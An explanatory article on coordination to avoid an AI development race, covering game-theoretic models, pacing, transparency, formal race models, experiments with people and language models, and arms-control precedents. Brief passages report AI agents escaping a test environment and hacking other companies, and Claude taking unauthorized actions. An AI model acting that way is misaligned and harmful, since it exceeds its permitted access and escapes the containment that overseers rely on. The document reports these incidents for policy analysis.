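# Coordination and international agreements to avoid an AI development race

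## What an AI race is and who could restrain it

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence, in which the competitors value being first, or staying ahead, enough to give up some safety for speed. Most worry about a race concerns the few frontier developers, which are the companies or state projects that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each might prefer to test longer and release later if it knew that its rivals would do the same, but none wants to be the only one. Proposals for coordination, from conditions set by investors to treaties between governments, are meant to assure developers that their rivals will also hold back, or to punish those that don't.

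### What safety costs a competitor

Safety work uses time and staff that a developer could put into capability. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what careful development involves: testing systems, studying their likely social effects before release, delaying releases, and abandoning projects that fail a safety bar. A company that cuts back on this work can expect to gain on its rivals, so they cut back too. They all end up roughly where they started, but with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't behave this way. Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to regulation, liability and informed buyers, which together maintain a minimum level of safety. These safeguards are weaker for AI because buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, some of the harm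 falls on people who never bought it, and a lawsuit cannot remedy a catastrophe.

The argument depends on going first being an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better, since they can copy the leader's research. A race also does not need a finish line, because companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the word more narrowly, for actors whose main aim is to reach human-level general AI first. They denied that such a race had begun.

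Signs of the tradeoff were clear by 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) described how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. A few months later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered an index by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute that found weaker safety commitments across the largest companies and gave its top-ranked company a C+. Neither report shows that rivalry was the cause, though Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions.

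### Pacing, pauses and conditional promises

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. A pause is a temporary halt to specified AI training or research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, found the term vague and proposed making it more specific by naming the research activities that pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and moving resources from those activities into safety work and into spreading existing AI.

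Individual companies have paused briefly and narrowly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes one case. A pause across the frontier is much harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expected that it would slow or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so. This is close to a conditional commitment, which is a promise of restraint that takes effect only if named rivals verifiably do the same. It is in tension with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

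### Two games, two remedies

Whether a conditional promise can work depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other would keep its promise. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, has two simple models of this choice. In the tables below, A and B are two developers or two states, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

The first is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum:

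| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

The second is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. The payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rearranged so that A's stands first:

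| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. A side that breaks mutual restraint lowers its payoff from 10 to 2, and one that stops while the other still races lowers it from 1 to 0.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the assurance game, restraint has an expected value of 10p for A, and racing has 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice whenever p exceeds one ninth, about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint has an expected value of 3p and racing has 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, so restraint would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would do better by racing.

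A penalty does help, because a fine worth more than 1 brings the reward for racing against a restrained rival below 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A fine above 2 makes restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. Penalties also depend on information, since fines have to double to have the same effect if inspectors catch only half the cheats.

In the assurance game, restraint depends mostly on information. Katzke and Futerman point out that checks make cheating visible without changing the payoffs, so neither side expects to get away with it. They add that the checks can be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is worth much more than mutual racing. That conclusion depends on the payoff for restraining alone. If that payoff were −50 instead of 0, as it might be for a government that feared ending up at its rival's mercy, A would need to be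 about 86% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

### Which game the competitors are playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the industry's position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and many advocates of racing reason the same way about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racers see the situation this way but dispute the payoffs. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival can steal models or sabotage data centres, and a small lead may not bring dominance. If the rival shows restraint, racing is then worth 3, the same as restraint. They acknowledge that the exact numbers mean little, but the order of the payoffs matters, and two governments may rank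 the outcomes differently if they disagree about how dangerous racing is or how much the winner would gain.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this dependence with two states. If both consider uncontrolled AI costly enough, both pause. If they consider it less costly and are nearly level in AI development, both race. Two cases fall in between: the assurance game, and a lopsided case in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it. Reassurance is useless in the lopsided case because the laggard already knows that the leader has paused and sees this as a chance to get ahead.

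A bleaker possibility is Deadlock, in which neither side wants an agreement at all. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure, since two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get only 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, though each is still tempted to play unsafe in every round. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing is stable when it is high.

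Two companies can face more than one of these situations at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That seems right, and it suggests that companies will agree on common safety tests sooner than on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

### Compute, automated research and the state of the frontier

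A limit on the speed of AI development needs something to measure, and the usual candidate is compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI models. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. For a standard language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 26 days. That many chips fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power, so outsiders have something to count. Compute becomes a weaker measure as algorithms improve, because the same capability then takes fewer FLOP.

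Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, could increase the temptation to race, because a small lead could widen quickly if systems speed up their own improvement. In its extreme form, called recursive self-improvement, a system designs and develops its own successor. Fist and Khan divide the work into software engineering and "research taste", the choice of which experiments are worth running. On one engineering test, speeding up the code that trains a small model, Anthropic reported that the speedup its models achieved rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The evidence on research taste is weaker. In cases selected because the human researcher had chosen a poor next step, Anthropic's best model at the time proposed a better one 64% of the time, but where the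 researcher had chosen well, models did better only about a fifth of the time.

As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the leading labs. Chinese developers produce the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but trail the frontier by some months. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that this length had risen from about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, and that it was doubling roughly every four months, or eightfold a year. METR estimated 16 hours or more for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is close to the limit of what METR's tasks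 could measure.

### Who could do the restraining

Funders, such as investors and public grant-makers, can write safety conditions into a contract and withhold the next payment if the developer breaks them. But their own interests discourage restraint, because roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

Companies and research institutions control training runs, release dates and the people who understand both, so they can act immediately. But they cannot compel rivals to do the same, and Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The usual obstacle is competition law, although Askell and colleagues argue that companies that agree on a level of safety can still compete over everything else. Their example of successful self-regulation is the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which may have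 succeeded because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

Third-party regulators are outside the companies and control what the law allows within their own territory. They can demand documents, impose fines, and rely on third-party assessors, the outside evaluators or auditors who examine a company's models or safety practices. But regulators have no authority beyond their borders, and developers can move. These limits may be why the lead sponsors of three American state laws on frontier AI, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), asked the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

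States control chip exports, intelligence services and the laws that bind their own companies, and only they can offer a foreign government restraint in return for restraint. But no higher authority fines a state that breaks a treaty. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so a treaty is most likely to work if states are already in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the others do.

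### What "transparency" covers

All four depend on knowing what developers are doing. A transparency requirement is a binding duty to disclose specified facts about AI development, either to the public or in confidence to a regulator or treaty body. Which facts must be disclosed varies a good deal.

A published safety plan sets out how a developer intends to handle danger. Outsiders can hold the company to it, but the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did. Capability reports describe what the models can do. They matter most for models still inside the company, since developers appear to use their best systems for weeks or months before release, according to Fist and Khan. Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, but only if the developer notices it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.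 Opening sites to inspection goes furthest, because outsiders see for themselves. Amodei proposes a version of this in which evaluators are embedded in companies with access like that of employees, modeled on bank supervisors.

Public disclosure lets researchers, customers and rivals all read the same document. Confidential disclosure suits details that an attacker or competitor could exploit, but everyone else must trust whoever receives them. That can be a serious drawback in an assurance game, because a report held confidentially by an American agency does not reassure the Chinese government.

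Disclosure also doesn't prove that a declaration is true or that a rule is kept. Verification means that someone other than the discloser checks both. Anthropic distinguishes verification from the lower standard of detectability, and considers even detectability hard to achieve because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because satellites can detect massive data centres. Both views can be right, since satellite images can show the building but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out requires closer inspection, which creates a transparency–security tradeoff, because inspection strong enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

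Sharing information carries a risk even when the information is honest and well guarded. The laggard may learn from a capability report how far behind it is and be tempted to cut safety to catch up, even if the same report reassures the leader.

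## Whether knowing a rival's progress calms a race or speeds it up

Since at least 2013, researchers have built formal models of how information about rivals affects a race. The models disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about what rivals learn and whether rivals can still respond. The experiments are newer, and they are less conclusive because players could always see their rivals' progress.

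### A model in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on this model. Each of n teams has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

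A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a higher μ makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which matters little if μ is 10 and a great deal if μ is 0.5.

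Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They do this for three information conditions: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Under full information, the result depends only on enmity and the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The leader wins with a safety level of

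s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, and enmity is 1, so losing is worth nothing to either team. The gap is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, it would score 0.9 (its capability minus its safety level), and the rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The rival would then have nearly a 20% chance of a success worth 1. At 0.3 the leader scores 1.1, which the rival can match only by giving up all precautions, so it gains nothing by trying. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the rival then gets 0.3 whether it loses or cuts its safety far enough to win.

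Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | No information | Own capability only | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, a team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would improve its odds only slightly and endanger a prize it may already be about to win. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams cut safety, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. If teams know each other's capability as well, strong teams also cut safety whenever the two are close. Two teams with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 would choose safety levels of 0.95 and 0.9 if each knew only its own capability. If both knew both numbers,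 the leader would lower its safety level to 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from true information, and suggest that teams might keep their private knowledge secret when enmity is high. They also note an exception, shown in the bottom row of the table. When enmity is low and cutting corners gives a team a large advantage, full information is safer than private information. They concede that secrecy hinders trust and so makes agreements harder to reach. The safest condition, in which teams don't know even their own capabilities, is hardly a policy option. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were effectively in that position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was, but developers now test their models against one another's on public benchmarks.

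### Rivals who are level and rivals who are far apart

In the example, the two teams' capabilities, 1.9 and 1.8, are almost equal. If the weaker team had a capability of 0.4 instead, full information would let the leader move from 0.95 to complete safety, since its rival could not catch up even by abandoning every precaution. Disclosure therefore reduces competition when rivals learn that they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety when they learn that they are close.

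To find out which effect is larger, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. In their version, two states compete, and the one with the higher score only has a better chance of winning. If its lead in score is d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race, or how likely a small lead is to win. With a lead of 0.1, the front-runner wins 52% of the time if m is 1, about 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which any lead is certain to win.

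Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that, a tiny edge no longer settles the race, so states that know they are level have much less reason to cut safety to gain one, and quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, most of the risk comes from weak states hoping that their rival is weak too, and their calculation changes more slowly as luck matters more. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness.

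It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when success depends on a search through many uncertain ideas. By that reasoning, the AI race is more decisive if progress comes from scaling up known methods than if it depends on a new idea. Automated AI research could make the race even more decisive by widening small leads. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. This case probably fits AI better than the basic model does, because an AI system from the second-placed company could also cause a disaster.

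The paper's historical examples fit the theory unevenly. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its lead with Sputnik in October 1957, when the two space programs were close, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite by the following January. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons program, and its rivals did not start programs in response. In the missile race of the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of an arsenal they did not have. The US Air Force believed them, and the United States built up quickly before learning in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The authors argue that proof of real Soviet strength might have discouraged the Americans, but the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The episode is better evidence against unverified claims than for or against openness.

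Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a larger gap between rivals lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A developer that is far behind and dreads its rival's victory may take risks rather than give up.

### Seeing whether a rival slows down

The teams in these models choose their safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. Real developers make such choices repeatedly, so they can also use information about a rival to tell whether that rival is holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, centers on this possibility.

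In their model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard does not fall as the leader moves further above the threshold. Pacing means advancing at speed g, exactly along the threshold.

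Profits create the temptation to go faster. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises, with α greater than β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at only g(α − β), but the firms survive. Joint pacing from the threshold therefore pays at least as well as joint racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing as profitable as it is under the changing hazard the firms face. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, with time in years, the cutoff is 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. Firms accept this very high risk because the model counts only the profits they would lose. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would pace at a lower risk.

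The inequality compares two payoffs and does not by itself establish what the firms will do. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately, the same condition is enough to make pacing an equilibrium, but racing can be one too. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, and its rival does not slow down in response. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. The table below uses illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, a discount rate of 30% a year, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold. Payoffs are multiples of current annual profit.

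| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

The middle row resembles an assurance game. Faster safety research helps in this model because a higher g lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.8, joint pacing would have a higher payoff than joint racing once the hazard reaches 0.04 a year.

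Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new internal model stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, before its developer deploys it. A firm that breaks the pacing arrangement can now race unseen throughout the lag and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices and starts racing too. A longer lag therefore makes breaking the arrangement more tempting. At a hazard of 0.15 and the other values above, their formula implies that pacing survives a lag of up to about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about four months, which is uncomfortably close to the weeks or months for which developers appear to keep their best systems in-house.

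Early disclosure affects whether pacing can be sustained only when the effective hazard is between the lower and upper cutoffs. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained however long the lag in seeing a rival's progress, and below the lower cutoff it cannot be sustained even with no lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in a company, such as METR, could shorten the lag by tracking internal research. A shorter lag would not guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

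### When faster detection backfires

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which a firm that stops developing can never restart, and its rival learns of this only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough on average, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops alone falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps racing. Fast detection prevents this as long as each firm knows that the other is rational.

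Faster news can destroy an agreement to stop when a firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. The firms could still agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to keep going until it saw that the other had stopped. When news is slow, the firm that waits runs the risk of disaster for longer, which gives it a reason to stop on the agreed date. Faster news weakens that reason. In the paper's numerical example, with about an 8% chance that the rival would ever stop, a simultaneous stop is possible when the average delay in news is longer than about 2.3 units of time. Racing is the only equilibrium when the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3. With shorter delays, one firm can stop first because a rational rival will quickly follow.

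Partial improvements in monitoring can therefore do harm when trust is low. This result depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop, which gives each a strong reason to want the other to stop first. A temporary pause would carry less of this risk.

### A safety warning as news of progress

Companies also disclose dangers, and a competitor can learn from these disclosures even if they contain no technical details. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders patch the software, but it also showed competitors that such a model existed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) opens with this case and models how such a warning affects a rival. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.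 There is better evidence that companies react to rumors of progress. OpenAI said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough.

In the model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning proves the danger is real but doesn't directly reveal the laboratory's progress. Because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, a rival can infer that the laboratory is more likely to be advanced. The rival wants to accelerate if it believes the laboratory is advanced but can still be caught, though the proven danger makes it somewhat more cautious.

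Five numbers determine the result. Of the laboratories with a dangerous finding, a share q are advanced. The rival accelerates only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least u. An advanced laboratory loses K_H if the rival accelerates, and a less advanced one loses K_L, which is smaller. The laboratory gains b from a warning, because defenders act on it or because someone rewards it for reporting. When q is greater than u, the rival accelerates after a share x of warnings, where

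x = b/B, up to a maximum of 1, and B = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

With q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and b = 1.4, B is 2.8, so the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. If it always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by sending a warning and gain only 1.4. Advanced laboratories would therefore keep quiet, all warnings would come from less advanced ones, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If it never accelerated, both types would report equally often, and the rival would see a 60% chance that the sender was advanced, which is above its 40% threshold for accelerating. When the rival accelerates half the time, advanced laboratories report a little less than half as often as the others. The rival then sees a 40% chance that the sender is advanced and is indifferent between accelerating and not.

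Raising the reward for warnings to b = 2.1 makes laboratories warn more often, but the rival then accelerates after 75% of warnings instead of 50%. The rival's belief about who sends them stays at 40%, so the published warnings would look much the same as before, and an observer could easily miss the rival's new response.

Ding also considers a confidential channel to defenders that the rival cannot see. Some advanced laboratories move to it, while less advanced ones keep warning in public. In Ding's main numerical example, the share of public warnings that prompt the rival to accelerate falls from 60.6% to 8.3%, even though confidential reports reach fewer defenders and the rival's belief about who sends public warnings does not change. If the rival accelerated any more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and public warnings would not indicate progress.

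Ding's formula for accident risk can also be used to compare voluntary warnings with compulsory ones. In the example, 20% of projects produce a dangerous finding. A public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, a confidential one lowers it by 2, and acceleration by the rival raises it by 4. Ding calculates the effect of the voluntary arrangements. The figures for compulsory reporting come from the same formula, assuming that every laboratory complies.

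| Reporting rule | Change in overall accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | −0.02 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | −0.16 |
| Compulsory and public | +0.20 |
| Compulsory and confidential | −0.40 |

Compulsory publication does badly because laboratories can no longer select what to publish, so the rival always concludes that the sender is probably advanced and always accelerates. Compulsory confidential reporting does best because defenders learn of every danger and the rival learns nothing. The example's numbers are invented, and different ones could favor publication, for instance if defenders could do much more with a public warning. Leaks would also narrow the difference between confidential reporting and publication. Ding adds that compulsory rules may change which tests companies run, and a company that must report whatever it finds may not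 look as hard.

In the model, voluntary warnings reduce accident risk overall if laboratories receive no outside reward for them, even though some warnings prompt a rival to accelerate. A laboratory that warns takes on the burden of reporting and may face a faster rival, so it would warn only if the reduction in its own accident risk outweighed these disadvantages. The argument fails if the laboratory gains publicity or a subsidy from warning, or if acceleration endangers people whose losses the laboratory ignores.

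### How people behave in a laboratory race

The main experiment on AI races uses a game adapted from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers moved s times as fast as safe ones but risked a setback with probability p. In a short race for a large prize, unsafe development spread even though everyone would have done better if all were safe, provided p was between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). This range is called the "dilemma zone", and for s = 1.5 it runs from 33% to 78%. At lower risks, unsafe development was better for everyone, and at higher risks, safe development spread without help.

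In the simulation, an unsafe developer might also be found out and lose its earnings for that round. This risk does not shift the boundaries of the dilemma zone in a short race, because one round's earnings are trivial next to the prize. It does discourage unsafe development in a long race, where those earnings matter more.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han tested a version of the game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe development, which advanced it one step per round, and unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front won a 100-unit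 prize, but a setback could then wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of its choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had registered in advance a prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. Participants' general appetite for risk, which a separate task measured, did not predict their choices either. Both results are awkward for the theory, since a standard version of the authors' own evolutionary model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 60% and almost none at 90%. They later added the 10% group, which played unsafe more often than the other two. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the discussion agree on this one.)

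An exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after seeing these results, found that people were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so, and that those who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later. In the main regression, players who had just played safe had about 1.9 times the odds of playing unsafe next if their rival had just played unsafe. In the analysis registered in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

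The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but only when both sides had just played safe, and the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

The experiment also leaves the effect of transparency open, because every participant saw the rival's previous move, earnings, accumulated risk and position throughout, and there was no comparison group without this information. If people do copy unsafe moves, visibility could spread recklessness, but it could equally spread caution. Domingos and Han list transparency among the measures that future experiments should test. The setback in the experiment also affected only the player who suffered it, whereas the disasters in most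 of the formal models harm everyone.

### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-player game with seven language models, a cheap substitute for human participants. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but the average doesn't show the large differences in how players behaved. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano followed just three, mostly safe, in 95% of its races.

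The best predictor of behavior also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. An experiment on transparency could therefore produce different results depending on which model is used.

Some models may not have understood the game well enough to play it. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the effect of the next move 22% of the time. A player that loses track of who is ahead cannot respond sensibly to information about a rival's progress. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven models compared with people, and stronger models may track the race far better.

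The model's choices also changed with how the game was presented, even when the game itself stayed the same. Giving the model the correct arithmetic for each move raised unsafe play from 52% to 61%. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's behavior only if P meant safe. The researchers treat their findings as exploratory, and such results are a poor guide to how companies or governments would respond to disclosure.

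### Assumptions that decide the sign of the effect

The effect of knowing a rival's progress depends most on whether developers can respond to what they learn. In a race where each team chooses its safety level once, teams can learn only who is ahead, and this knowledge does harm when they are nearly level and a small lead is decisive. If developers can adjust as they go, they can also learn who is holding back and make their own restraint depend on their rivals' restraint. This is how openness sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. AI development is closer to this second case because companies train and release models repeatedly, although a sudden takeoff in automated research could make it more like a single decisive contest.

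Knowing a rival's progress can calm a race only if racing is dangerous enough to make restraint worthwhile and the competitors agree that it is. Openness cannot create a shared interest in slowing down, so two states that both put the risk at 2% a year might watch each other perfectly and still race. Trust matters too, because a state that expects its rival to race regardless has little reason to stop first, even if the rival would quickly see that it had stopped.

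News of a rival's lead makes a developer speed up if the lead looks beatable and discourages it if the lead looks insurmountable. In Ding's model, the trailing developer speeds up because it can still catch up. Frontier developers are often close in capability, which is when disclosing capabilities is most likely to provoke a response.

Who receives the information also matters, and the models reach different conclusions about it. Confidential reports to defenders avoid alerting a rival but cannot reassure it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms detect racing by watching each other's capabilities, so the monitoring that sustains restraint also reveals who is ahead. An outside assessor might sustain restraint without revealing this by examining a company's internal models and telling its rivals only whether it had stayed within an agreed limit. The rivals would have to trust the assessor and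 get the result before a cheating company could build a useful lead.

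## What nuclear, chemical and biological arms treaties show about mandatory openness

Arms control has long included the idea of an assessor who tells rivals only whether they have kept to a limit. Since 1946 governments have proposed or created several international inspectorates, and at other times they have sent their own inspectors into each other's factories. This history suggests how much compulsory disclosure can achieve between states that distrust each other, and why states often refuse it.

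### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed putting the technology under an international Atomic Development Authority. Under the plan set out in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), the authority would first collect complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. It would own or manage all dangerous work, such as producing bomb material, and license and inspect the rest. Baruch argued that this division would make inspection easier, since anyone else running a dangerous plant would plainly be breaking the rules. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

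The order of these steps was a serious problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Americans would have learned about Soviet resources before giving up much themselves, and could then have withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to show both at once. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own law.

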